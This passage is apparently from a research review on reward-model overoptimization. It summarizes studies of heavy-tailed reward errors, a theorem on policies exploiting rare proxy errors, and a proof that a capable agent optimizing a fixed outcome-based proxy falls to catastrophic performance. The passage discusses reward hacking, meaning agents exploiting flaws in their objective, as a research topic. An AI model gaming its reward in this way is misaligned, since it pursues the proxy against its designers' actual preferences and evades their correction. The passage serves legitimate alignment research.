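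Current reward models probably don't behave this way. Kwa and colleagues tested one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on up to 30,000 random token sequences and on 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and one test was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They warn that future reward models could have heavier tails, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

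The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence will more likely grow. They worry more about methods that fix the divergence, where a policy can raise its proxy reward only by making its rare errors more extreme or its other responses worse. A bounded reward prevents the problem, so this argument doesn't apply to ScaleRL and similar methods, which base the reward only on whether the answer is right.

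### A fixed objective and a more capable policy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens as the optimizer improves. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. The designer fixes this proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences, and does little good and little harm. In their example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there. The second knows the environment well but optimizes a reward unrelated to the designer's preferences. It can do much worse because it may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

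Marklund and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy ends up below the catastrophe threshold unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the preferences. Preference data contain little of this information. If a developer picks the pairs without knowing which response people prefer, each comparison adds at most one bit, so Aouad and colleagues' 300,000 comparisons contain at most about 37 kilobytes. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results.

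This is again a rise followed by a fall, with capability in place of KL divergence. A curve fitted to weak policies would cover only the range where more capability helps, so even a good fit would not show where the decline begins. Gao and colleagues' results can't show this either, because both of their policies were tiny compared with the agents in this theory.

In practice, the most important assumption is that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, were harmless, and that developers could typically fix the objective. Bai and colleagues did something similar when they kept collecting comparisons from their latest policies. A scaling law for that kind of training would need to include the number of corrections as a variable, as Gao and colleagues' untested formula for k stages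 of retraining does.
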